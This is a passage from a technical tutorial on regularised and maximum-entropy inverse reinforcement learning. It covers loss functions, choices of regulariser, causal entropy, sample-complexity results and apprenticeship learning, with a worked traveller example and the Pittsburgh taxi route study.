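At the minimum, the softmax equals her frequencies, so each route's reward is the logarithm of its frequency plus a constant. Choosing the constant so that route 3 has zero reward gives w₁ = log 6 ≈ 1.79 for saving time and w₂ = log 3 ≈ 1.10 for saving money. Exact fitting could only set both weights to zero or ignore all but her favourite route. The regularised loss uses every trip, and under the resulting weights the time saved on route 1 is worth about 1.6 times the money saved on route 2.

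The regulariser also keeps rare choices from having too much effect. Under exact fitting, a single trip on route 3 in ten years made all three routes equal. If she took route 1 on 60% of those days, the entropy-regularised loss instead puts route 3 about 7.7 units below route 1.

If she never took route 3, its frequency would be zero and the logarithm would be minus infinity. The loss would then keep falling as the reward for route 3 fell, without ever reaching a minimum. This often happens with short recordings, so practical methods bound the reward.

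### The loss as a measure of difference in behaviour

The loss also measures how far the demonstrator's behaviour is from the best policy for r. The *Bregman divergence* of a convex function h̄ between two points μ and μ′ is

D(μ, μ′) = h̄(μ) − h̄(μ′) − ⟨∇h̄(μ′), μ − μ′⟩.

Draw the plane that is tangent to the graph of h̄ at μ′. The divergence is the height of the graph above this plane at μ. It is never negative, and for a strictly convex function it is zero only when the two points coincide. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

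L(r) = D(μ_E, μ_r).

The proof takes one substitution. If μ_r is not on the edge of M, a small move from it in any direction within M leaves J unchanged to first order, so the reward r and the gradient ∇h̄(μ_r) have the same inner product with μ_r − μ_E. Substituting ∇h̄(μ_r) for r in the definition of the loss then gives the divergence.

The proof needs two conditions to keep μ_r off the boundary. First, the regulariser must be *steep*, meaning its gradient grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, so the best policy gives every action a positive probability. Second, every policy must spend some minimum share of its time in every state, which is true if the process can start in any state.

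For Shannon entropy, the divergence is

L(r) = τ Σ_s ν_E(s) Σ_a π_E(a|s) log( π_E(a|s) / π_r(a|s) ),

where ν_E(s) is the share of time the demonstrator spends in state s and π_r is the best policy for r. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from her policy to π_r, so the traveller's initial loss of 0.20 is the KL divergence from her frequencies to a uniform choice. Minimising it is also a form of maximum likelihood, which the next section explains.

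A small loss now means the two policies behave alike. If the loss is ε, the absolute differences between their action probabilities sum to at most √(2ε/τ), averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. After five steps, the traveller's loss is 0.011, so the bound is 0.15, and the actual sum is 0.10. Without a regulariser, even a loss of zero does not guarantee similar behaviour, because many policies can be equally good under the same reward.

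### Choosing a regulariser

A regulariser amounts to an assumption about how people make mistakes. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) connects regularised decision problems to ones in which random noise disturbs the rewards, so each can help interpret the other. Using Shannon entropy as the regulariser corresponds to assuming that a person adds an independent random error to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which economists use in the multinomial logit model of consumer choice.

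The Tsallis entropies are a family of alternatives with a parameter α:

H_α(p) = (1 − Σ_a p(a)^α) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. With α = ½, the probability of a bad action falls only as the inverse square of how bad it is, so large mistakes remain fairly common. With α = 2, the best policy is the *sparsemax*, which gives zero probability to any action that is sufficiently worse than the others.

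The table compares the three regularisers when τ = 1, with the α = 2 penalty scaled by ½ as in Geist and colleagues. The middle columns give the chance of choosing the worse of two options when their rewards differ by 0.5, 5 or 10. The last column gives route 2's value as a share of route 1's, inferred from the traveller's choices under each regulariser, with route 3 worth zero.

| Regulariser | Gap 0.5 | Gap 5 | Gap 10 | Route 2 relative to route 1 |
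|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 38% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 61% |
| Tsallis, α = ½ | 34% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Tsallis, α = 2 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 40% |

All three regularisers rank the routes in the same order and fit her choice frequencies perfectly, but they give different estimates of how much she values saving money. We can't tell which estimate is right from her choices among these routes.

Her choices in other situations could in principle help distinguish between regularisers. If route 3 closed, Shannon entropy and Tsallis entropy with α = ½ would both predict that she takes route 1 on 67% of days, and Tsallis entropy with α = 2 would predict 65%. Estimating her rate with a standard error of one percentage point would take more than 2,000 days of observation. In practice, the analyst picks a regulariser for convenience or based on what psychologists know about similar choices.

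The choice of regulariser also affects how much the analyst can learn about actions that the demonstrator never takes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an example with two actions whose true rewards are 0 and 2. Under Shannon entropy, the demonstrator takes them 12% and 88% of the time, and the analyst can infer from these frequencies that the gap is exactly 2. Under a squared penalty, which behaves like Tsallis entropy with α = 2, she always takes the second action. Any gap of 1 or more would lead to the same behaviour, so the analyst learns only that the gap is at least 1. Shannon entropy and Tsallis entropy with α = ½ are both steep and avoid this problem, provided that people make the large mistakes that these regularisers predict.

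### A closed-form solution

If the analyst knows the demonstrator's policy and allows any reward at all, no search is necessary. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the following reward always makes her policy uniquely optimal:

r(s,a) = h′(a) − Σ_a′ π_E(a′|s) h′(a′) + h(π_E(·|s)),

where h′(a) is the derivative of h with respect to the probability of action a, taken at her policy. For Shannon entropy, this simplifies to r(s,a) = τ log π_E(a|s), which is the traveller's solution applied to every state. Geist and colleagues had an earlier formula, but it requires the transition probabilities and a way to work backwards from a policy to the values that produce it. Jeon and colleagues need only the regulariser and its gradient.

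*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach with recorded data. The method first estimates the demonstrator's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then uses least squares to select one of the many rewards consistent with that policy.

The closed form rewards an agent for doing whatever the demonstrator would probably do, so it only restates her policy in different units. A reward explains her behaviour only if it comes from a class too small to fit every possible policy. Suppose the traveller's reward can depend on time saved but not on money. The best fit is then w₁ = log 3, which predicts frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the loss can't fall below 0.052. The analyst can infer from the remaining loss that something besides time makes her prefer route 2 to route 3.

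### An algorithm for several demonstrators

In larger problems with a restricted class of rewards, the analyst has to search. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider K demonstrators who share one reward but act in different environments, such as drivers with the same priorities in different cities. They add up the K losses, which gives another convex function, and minimise it over rewards whose absolute values sum to at most one. The algorithm starts from any reward in this class and repeats four steps:

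1. For each environment, solve the forward problem, which means finding a policy that is close to the best for the current reward.
2. Run each policy to produce sample trajectories, and estimate its occupancy measure by counting.
3. Subtract each demonstrator's estimated occupancy measure from that of the policy in her environment, add up the differences, and move the reward a small step in the opposite direction.
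4. If the new reward lies outside the class, replace it with the nearest reward inside. This is called *projection*.

The output is the average of the rewards from all iterations. Sampling noise may make individual rewards fluctuate, but the loss is convex, so the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every demonstrator's loss under the final reward is at most ε. It requires 256K²/ε² updates and

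128K log(6SA/δ) / ε²

recorded trajectories from each demonstrator, for S states, A actions and a failure probability of δ. Two demonstrators on a grid of 36 squares with four actions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, would need 102,400 updates and about 250,000 trajectories each. These are worst-case figures.

The guarantee depends heavily on the forward solver. On each call, the solver must return a policy within ε/(4K) of the best, except with a very small probability. In the example, the policy must be within 0.0125 of the best, with less than a one in ten million chance of failure per call. Value iteration can do this on a small grid with known transition probabilities.

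The demonstrators must also be optimal for the same reward, apart from a misspecification error. If their regularised returns can differ from the optimal policies' by up to ε_mis under some reward in the class, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Kε_mis, and more recordings don't reduce the extra term.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 6 by 6 grid with two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They used Shannon entropy with τ = 0.3, ran 30,000 updates, and varied the number of trajectories per demonstrator from a thousand to a million. All the experiments ran on a laptop within a day. The recovered reward got closer to the true one with more trajectories, but getting close took a great many. With too few, the algorithm fits chance variation in the recorded trajectories, because the gradient is zero only when the learner's occupancy measure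 matches the recorded one.

A smaller class of rewards reduces the need for data. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, the 2023 paper gives a sufficient number of trajectories for a single demonstrator:

(32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ),

where R is the largest absolute value of any feature. The number of states doesn't appear, and doubling the number of features adds little. With this much data, and with the loss minimised exactly, the policy trained on the learned reward has a regularised return within ε of the demonstrator's under her true reward. Two features between 0 and 1 still require about 14,000 trajectories for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

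Later work improves the dependence on ε. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies entropy-regularised problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are linear in the features. It proves that the excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Cutting this error tenfold therefore takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times under a 1/ε² bound. The result holds even if no reward in the class makes the demonstrator optimal, and it doesn't require every policy to visit every state.

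### Where the convexity ends

The loss is convex in the reward, but training adjusts the parameters that determine the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is also convex in the weights. It is generally not convex in the weights of a neural network, because the network's output depends on them nonlinearly.

The loss can be non-convex even when the network has only two weights. Let the traveller's reward for route 1 be the product ab, and fix the rewards for routes 2 and 3 at their fitted values of 1.10 and 0. The loss is zero when ab = 1.79, for example at a = b = 1.34 and at a = b = −1.34. Halfway between these points, at a = b = 0, the loss is 0.38, which is above the chord joining them. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient descent starting there never moves.

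Jeon and colleagues tested regularised IRL with networks of this general kind. Their method alternates between training two networks. The first learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the reward is taken from it. The second learns a policy for that reward. If the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the best possible first network gives the closed-form reward. Jeon and colleagues compared a plain reward network with a structured one, which computes the reward from a set of action probabilities using the closed-form formula.

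In the simplest test, the demonstrator chose among four actions. When she took all of them, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, both networks recovered the correct rewards under all five regularisers tested. When she never took two of the actions, the plain network got their rewards wrong, because the learner had stopped trying them by the end of training and the network had no recent data about them. The structured network got those rewards right because its probabilities must sum to one.

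In the second test, which used 1,000 demonstrations, the agent moved across a plane in one of eight directions towards three targets. Both networks produced similarly good imitation during training. The researchers then discarded the learner and trained new agents from scratch on the finished rewards, which better tests whether the reward contains the relevant information. Agents trained on the structured network's reward came closer to the demonstrator.

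The third test used four simulated robots with continuous movements and 100 demonstrations for each. The learner matched the demonstrator's score on three of them, but not on the four-legged Ant within two million steps. Imitation was usually closest with Tsallis entropy (α = 2) and least close with Shannon entropy. However, new agents trained on the finished rewards did not closely match the demonstrator's behaviour, so the method had learned to imitate without producing a reward that could teach another agent to do the same. High scores during training did not reveal this problem.

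An inexact forward solver causes a different problem. If its policy's regularised return is ε below the best, the computed slope still gives a lower bound on the loss everywhere, though the bound is lower by ε. Small errors of known size are therefore harmless, and the guarantee for several demonstrators allows for them. In large problems, however, the solver is usually another neural network that searches over policies, and nobody knows how far its answer is from the best.

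Such errors also make rewards look better than they are. The true loss compares the demonstrator with the best policy, but the analyst has only the policy that the solver found, so the measured loss is too low if that policy is poor. At the extreme, a solver that starts from a copy of the demonstrator's policy and fails to improve on it gives a loss of zero and a gradient of zero for every reward. Rerunning the solver from several starting policies is a partial check, because finding a policy with a higher regularised return raises the measured loss towards its true value.

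## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case

With Shannon entropy as the regulariser, minimising the suboptimality loss is the same problem as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the most popular form of IRL. The original derivation of maximum-entropy IRL started from a different question, namely what an observer should believe about a demonstrator's behaviour after seeing only some averages of it.

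*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) describes each trajectory ζ by its feature totals f(ζ), such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of left turns. Let f̃ be the average of these totals over the demonstrator's trajectories. The observer looks for a probability distribution p(ζ) over all possible trajectories whose average features equal f̃. If the reward is a weighted sum θ·f(ζ), any such distribution has the same average return as the demonstrator's trajectories, whatever the weights θ are.

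Usually many distributions match the averages. Suppose the observer knows only that the traveller from the earlier example saves time on 60% of days. Any split of the other 40% between routes 2 and 3 is then possible. Ziebart and colleagues apply a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy:

maximise −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ), subject to Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ p(ζ) = 1.

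For the traveller this gives the even split, 20% each, because nothing in the data favours either route.

### From entropy to likelihood

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier θ_k to each feature constraint and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to p(ζ) to zero gives

−log p(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, and therefore p(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

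where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers act as reward weights, although the original problem contained no reward. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

Substituting this form back into the Lagrangian gives the dual problem:

minimise log Z(θ) − θ·f̃ over θ.

The first term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex, and the second is linear. The gradient is the model's average features minus the demonstrator's, so it is zero exactly when the two match.

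The dual is also a maximum-likelihood problem. The log probability of one recorded trajectory is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ). The average over all the recordings is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), which is the dual objective with its sign reversed. So the weights that solve the entropy problem also make the recordings most probable.

The traveller's average features are 0.6 for time saved and 0.3 for money saved. Her three routes have rewards θ₁, θ₂ and 0, so Z = exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + 1, and matching the averages requires

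exp(θ₁)/Z = 0.6 and exp(θ₂)/Z = 0.3.

This leaves 1/Z = 0.1 for route 3, so Z = 10 and θ = (log 6, log 3), or about (1.79, 1.10). These are the weights that minimised the regularised loss. They also predict choices she has never faced. If a fourth route opened that saved both time and money, its weight in the sum would be 6 × 3 = 18, and the model predicts she would take it on 18 days out of 28.

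As before, no finite weights fit the data if she never took route 3. The analyst can bound the reward or let the model's feature averages differ from the recorded ones by a small tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire showing that this tolerance adds an ℓ1 penalty on θ to the dual, with a larger penalty for features whose averages are less certain. The dual remains convex with this penalty.

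Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the exponential form but make the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. This reward is not linear in θ, so convexity is no longer guaranteed, but it gave better predictions of how visitors walk around a museum gallery. It had 15 parameters, while a neural network with 1,601 predicted less well. However, the test used only four visitors' paths.

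### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a road map, cut them into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

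The map is an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at an intersection. A driver who chooses a turn always ends up on the corresponding road, so the dynamics are deterministic. A path has 22 features, which count the miles driven on each category of road and the turns of each kind. The researchers assumed that a driver's priorities don't depend on the destination, so they could fit the same θ to every trip. To save time, they considered only a class of reasonably good paths for each trip.

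Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, based on road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice made action by action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under the action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

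The maximum-margin method searches for weights under which the driver's route scores clearly higher than every alternative. The action-by-action model applies a softmax at each intersection to the value of the best route from there. Maximum entropy did significantly better than all of them, but it beat the next best method by only one or two percentage points.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has another advantage: it assigns a probability to every path, which maximum margin can't do. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer where a taxi is going from the first part of its trip. For example, a taxi heading west is unlikely to be going somewhere in the east.

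The study tested predictions of drivers' behaviour and did not compare the learned weights with anything the drivers said about their preferences. Its results are therefore evidence that the weights summarise what drivers do, but only indirect evidence that the weights measure what drivers want.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. To account for this, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied exp(θ·f(ζ)) by the probability of the transitions along ζ and rescaled the results to sum to one. They offered this as an approximation for problems in which randomness has little effect on behaviour.

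The approximation can be very inaccurate when randomness matters. Suppose a driver can take a main road with reward 2 or try a shortcut that has reward 5 if it is clear, which happens with probability 0.1, and reward 0 if it is blocked. The shortcut's expected reward is 0.5, so a sensible driver seldom tries it. The 2008 form gives a weight of e² = 7.4 to the main road, 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8 to a clear shortcut and 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 to a blocked one. The model therefore predicts that she takes the shortcut 68% of the time and finds it clear on 94% of those occasions. The rescaling has changed the probability that the shortcut is clear, which the driver cannot affect.

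Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to how this form values an action. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the form uses

log Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)) instead of Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The first expression is larger than the second whenever the possible next states differ in value, so the 2008 form gives risky actions too high a value. For the shortcut, it gives 2.76 instead of 0.5. The 2010 paper compares this to an agent who can accept a penalty to ignore the true odds.

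Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories while keeping the true transition probabilities doesn't work either. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) split that entropy into one part from the person's choices and one from the environment's transitions. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, even if the person doesn't like them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part from transitions "bonus entropy".

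The 2010 paper keeps only the first part, the *causal entropy*:

H(π) = the expected value of −Σ_t log π_t(a_t|s_t).

"Causal" means that the probability of an action may depend on what has already happened but not on how later transitions turn out. The observer now chooses the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's average features. When the dynamics are deterministic, the transitions have no entropy, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are then identical.

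In the example, the causal model predicts that the driver tries the shortcut 18% of the time. If an analyst observed this behaviour and fitted the main road's reward with the 2008 form, the estimate would be 4.3 instead of 2.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated games of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. The models learned from five 40-step recordings and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted better across six games.

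### The soft Bellman equations and the algorithm

Write φ(s,a) for the features of a single step, and set τ = 1. For a task with T steps, the policy that solves the causal-entropy problem satisfies

Q_t(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′),

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)),

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)),

with V_{T+1} = 0. These are the *soft Bellman equations*, the version of the earlier softmax formulas for a fixed number of steps. A discounted problem adds a factor of γ before the sum in the first line.

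The soft value of a state depends on how many good options it offers, as well as how good they are. In a 2008 example from Ziebart and colleagues, a driver can take three equally good paths from A to B. One turn at A leads to path 3, and the other leads to a fork between paths 1 and 2. The fork's soft value is higher by log 2, so the driver turns towards it two-thirds of the time and each path has probability one-third. The action-by-action model uses only the value of the best continuation. It gives each turn probability one-half, so paths 1 and 2 have probability one-quarter each, although they are as good as path 3. In action-by-action models, the best path isn't always the most probable.

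The fitting algorithm has five steps:

1. Average the feature totals of the recorded trajectories to get f̃, and choose starting weights, such as θ = 0.
2. Work backwards from the last step to the first with the soft Bellman equations. This gives the policy for the current θ.
3. Work forwards from the starting distribution. Multiply the probability of each state by the policy and the transition probabilities to get the probabilities of the states at the next step.
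4. Use these probabilities to compute the policy's average features, subtract them from f̃, and move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the averages match.

The two passes avoid listing trajectories one by one. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible action sequences, but each pass goes through the table of transitions only 20 times.

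### The same loss in other words

The causal-entropy problem is convex when written in terms of occupancy measures. It minimises the entropy penalty h̄(μ) over M, subject to linear equations that match the features. Gleave and Toyer call it non-convex because they write it in terms of the action probabilities at each step, which multiply along a trajectory, as in the example of the driver at two junctions. The 2010 paper avoids these products by using the probabilities of whole action sequences as its variables.

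The dual objective in these variables is

max over μ in M of J(r_θ, μ), minus ⟨r_θ, μ_E⟩,

where r_θ(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The suboptimality loss subtracts J(r_θ, μ_E) instead, and this differs from ⟨r_θ, μ_E⟩ only by h̄(μ_E), which doesn't depend on θ. Both objectives therefore have the same minimisers. Maximum-entropy IRL is the regularised problem with Shannon entropy and a reward that is linear in known features.

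The earlier KL formula for the loss also applies to whole trajectories. For a task with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in their 2026 paper that

L(r) = τ · KL(demonstrator's trajectories, learner's trajectories).

The demonstrator and the learner face the same transition probabilities, so these cancel in the ratio inside the KL divergence, leaving only the differences between their action probabilities.

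The KL divergence equals a constant minus the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under the learner's policy. With unlimited data, minimising the suboptimality loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation. If γ is less than 1, Gleave and Toyer restore this equivalence by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, but the result is no longer a true probability.

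### Why finite samples differ

With a finite number of recordings, the two methods can give different answers. Take one recorded trajectory. By the soft Bellman equations, the log probability of the action at step t is

r(s_t,a_t) + (expected V_{t+1} after s_t and a_t) − V_t(s_t).

Adding this up over all the steps gives

log-likelihood = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V₁(s₁) − Σ_t [ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − expected V_{t+1} ].

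Each square bracket measures how much better the next state was than the average outcome of her action. With deterministic dynamics, each action has only one possible outcome, so the brackets are zero and the other terms telescope to the return minus the initial soft value V₁. V₁ is convex in r, so the log-likelihood is concave and maximising it is a convex problem. With random dynamics, each bracket is a difference of two convex functions, which can be neither convex nor concave.

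The bracketed terms average to zero over the true dynamics, but generally not over a small number of recordings. The suboptimality loss omits these terms and stays convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the method that minimises this loss *min-max* IRL, because it finds the reward that minimises a maximum over policies.

They construct a small example in which the likelihood is not convex. A person starts in state x. Action a takes her to y, and action b takes her to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. In the single recording, she takes b, lands in y and takes a. The table gives the values of both objectives at two rewards and their midpoint, omitting the constant h̄(μ_E).

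| (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 3), halfway | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck on the wrong side. The min-max loss at the midpoint is below the average of the two ends, as convexity requires.

The likelihood still uses the data better. It scores her choice of b and then her choice of a, whereas under the min-max loss her chance arrival in y also counts as evidence of what she wants. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that removing the luck from the recorded averages makes better use of finite data but leads to a non-convex likelihood. Gleave and Toyer treat the two methods as equivalent, but note that this is only an approximation for finite data.

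The two methods agree on finite data under random dynamics for the closed-form rewards r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s). These rewards make every soft value zero, so all the brackets are zero too. Fitting such a reward amounts to *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions without a reward.

### How fast the estimate improves

For the min-max method with linear rewards, the excess KL divergence shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same rate for the squared error in the reward weights, measured so that errors with a larger effect on behaviour count for more. Both results require n to exceed a threshold and assume that every change in the weights changes behaviour.

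The constant in front of 1/n depends on the dynamics. If they are deterministic and the model is correct, classical statistics predicts an average excess KL divergence of about d/(2n) for d features. For the traveller's two weights, this is about 0.01 after 100 trips. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the rate for the weights in this setting by more than logarithmic factors.

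Random dynamics add a term to the constant, and this term grows with how much the feature totals vary by chance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood would avoid the extra term if the model is correct, but they haven't proved it, and there may be no efficient algorithm for maximizing the likelihood because it is non-convex. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much the extra term matters in practice. It is not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute under random dynamics, even for small tables of states and actions.

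### Do people make mistakes this way?

The main objection to maximum-entropy IRL is that people's errors need not follow the exponential form. Under this form, the relative odds of two trajectories depend only on the difference in their rewards. Suppose the traveller's scenic route gains a second, identical lane. If the analyst counts the lanes as separate routes, the predicted share of scenic trips rises from 10% to 18%, although nothing the traveller cares about has changed. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

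The model also treats each mistake as an independent random draw. A driver who has never heard of a shortcut misses it every day, so more recordings of her won't average out the error. The demonstrators who each knew only one portal made this kind of error, and adding more such demonstrators hardly helped the maximum-entropy method.

One reply is that the exponential form is a cautious prediction and needn't describe how people think. The 2010 paper proves that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any prediction, taken over all behaviours that match the observed features. *Log loss* is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to what happened.

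In the traveller example, the analyst might know only that she takes route 1 on 60% of days. Predicting 60/20/20 for the three routes then gives a log loss of 0.95 however she splits the other days between routes 2 and 3. Predicting 60/30/10 gives a loss of 0.90 if those are her actual frequencies, but 1.23 if she always takes route 3 on the other days. This argument supports the predicted behaviour but gives no reason to think θ measures what she wants.

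*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) offers a different defence. It assumes that drivers always choose optimally, and that their behaviour looks random because an observer can't see all their rewards. A driver might avoid a street because of roadworks that are missing from the data. Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this approach. The analyst still has to assume a distribution for the unseen rewards, which raises the same problem as choosing a regulariser.

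Some experiments suggest that the method also tolerates other kinds of error. In the pursuit games, the agents switched at random between policies that were optimal over different time horizons. In another test from the 2010 paper, a simulated mechanic diagnosed faults in a car, and the researchers added Gaussian noise to the value of each action before choosing the highest. Neither process produces exactly exponential errors. The causal model still predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon approached the minimum that the noise allowed. Both tests used simulated agents and scored predicted actions, so they don't show how well the method recovers the rewards of real people.

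The 1/n rate also holds when no reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. The estimate then approaches the reward whose predicted trajectories are closest to hers in KL divergence. For the driver who doesn't know about the shortcut, that reward may penalize the shortcut even though she doesn't dislike it.

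## Matching the demonstrator's performance without recovering the reward

An analyst who only wants a car that drives as well as the demonstrator doesn't need to know whether she dislikes the shortcut. In *apprenticeship learning*, the analyst looks for a policy whose return is close to the demonstrator's, or better, under every reward in some class R. If R contains her true reward, the policy performs about as well as she does, or better, under that reward, even though the analyst never identifies it.

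Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, express this goal as a single number to minimise, the learner's worst shortfall:

max over r in R of ⟨r, μ_E⟩ − ⟨r, μ⟩.

If the shortfall is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in R. The classic methods differ in which R they choose and how they search for μ.

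### Why matching average features is enough

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(s,a) of d known features. Write φ̄(μ) = Σ μ(s,a) φ(s,a) for the average features of a policy. Its return is w·φ̄(μ), so two policies with the same average features have the same return whatever the weights are. If the averages differ slightly, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in return:

|w·φ̄(μ) − w·φ̄(μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖φ̄(μ) − φ̄(μ_E)‖,

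where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If w has length at most 1 and the averages are within ε of each other, the returns are also within ε.

Maximum-entropy IRL also matches average features, but it picks the most random policy that does so. The guarantee of matching the demonstrator's performance holds for any policy with the same average features, even one that behaves quite differently from the demonstrator.

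### Abbeel and Ng's two procedures

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two ways to find such a policy. The *margin* procedure keeps a list of policies, which starts with an arbitrary one, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
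2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ and add it to the list.

Step 1 resembles Ng and Russell's linear program, but the limit on the length of w makes it a quadratic program.

When the procedure stops, the list contains, for every w, a policy that performs within ε of the demonstrator under w. Different reward weights may need different policies, though, and the analyst doesn't know the true weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore find the weighted average of the policies' features that lies closest to the demonstrator's features, which is at most ε away. At the start of each run, the learner draws one policy from the list, using these mixing weights as probabilities. The mixture needs at most d + 1 policies.

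The *projection* procedure does not need the quadratic program. It keeps a single point, the average features of the mixture so far, and uses the vector from that point to the demonstrator's features as the next reward weights. It then finds the best policy for this reward and moves to the point closest to the demonstrator's features on the line from the current point to the new policy's features.

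The traveller's average features, time and money saved, are (0.6, 0.3). The projection procedure starts from "always route 3", whose features are (0, 0), and runs as follows.

| Round | Reward weights | Best route | New average features | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30) | 1 | (0.60, 0) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0, 0.30) | 2 | (0.47, 0.22) | 0.15 |
| 3 | (0.13, 0.08) | 1 | (0.55, 0.19) | 0.12 |
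| 4 | (0.05, 0.11) | 2 | (0.51, 0.24) | 0.10 |

The mixture approaches her frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. The weights keep changing, favouring time in one round and money in the next, because they point towards the remaining mismatch. Abbeel and Ng say that their procedures need not recover the true reward and that their guarantee depends only on the match in features.

Both procedures stop after a number of rounds of order (d/ε²) log(d/ε), with returns scaled as averages per step. If the analyst estimates the demonstrator's features from recordings,

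(2d/ε²) · log(2d/δ)

trajectories are enough for a failure probability of δ. For two features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,750 trajectories. The number of states doesn't appear. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

### Five styles of driving

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator where the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The driver can only choose among three lanes and the verge on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The reward had 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the resulting policies and picked one.

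The learner reproduced all five styles. In the "nasty" style, which aims to hit as many cars as possible, the researcher was in a collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. In the "nice" style, the researcher's figure was zero and the learner's was 0.01%. The researchers never specified a true reward, so they could judge the match only by eye and by comparing average features.

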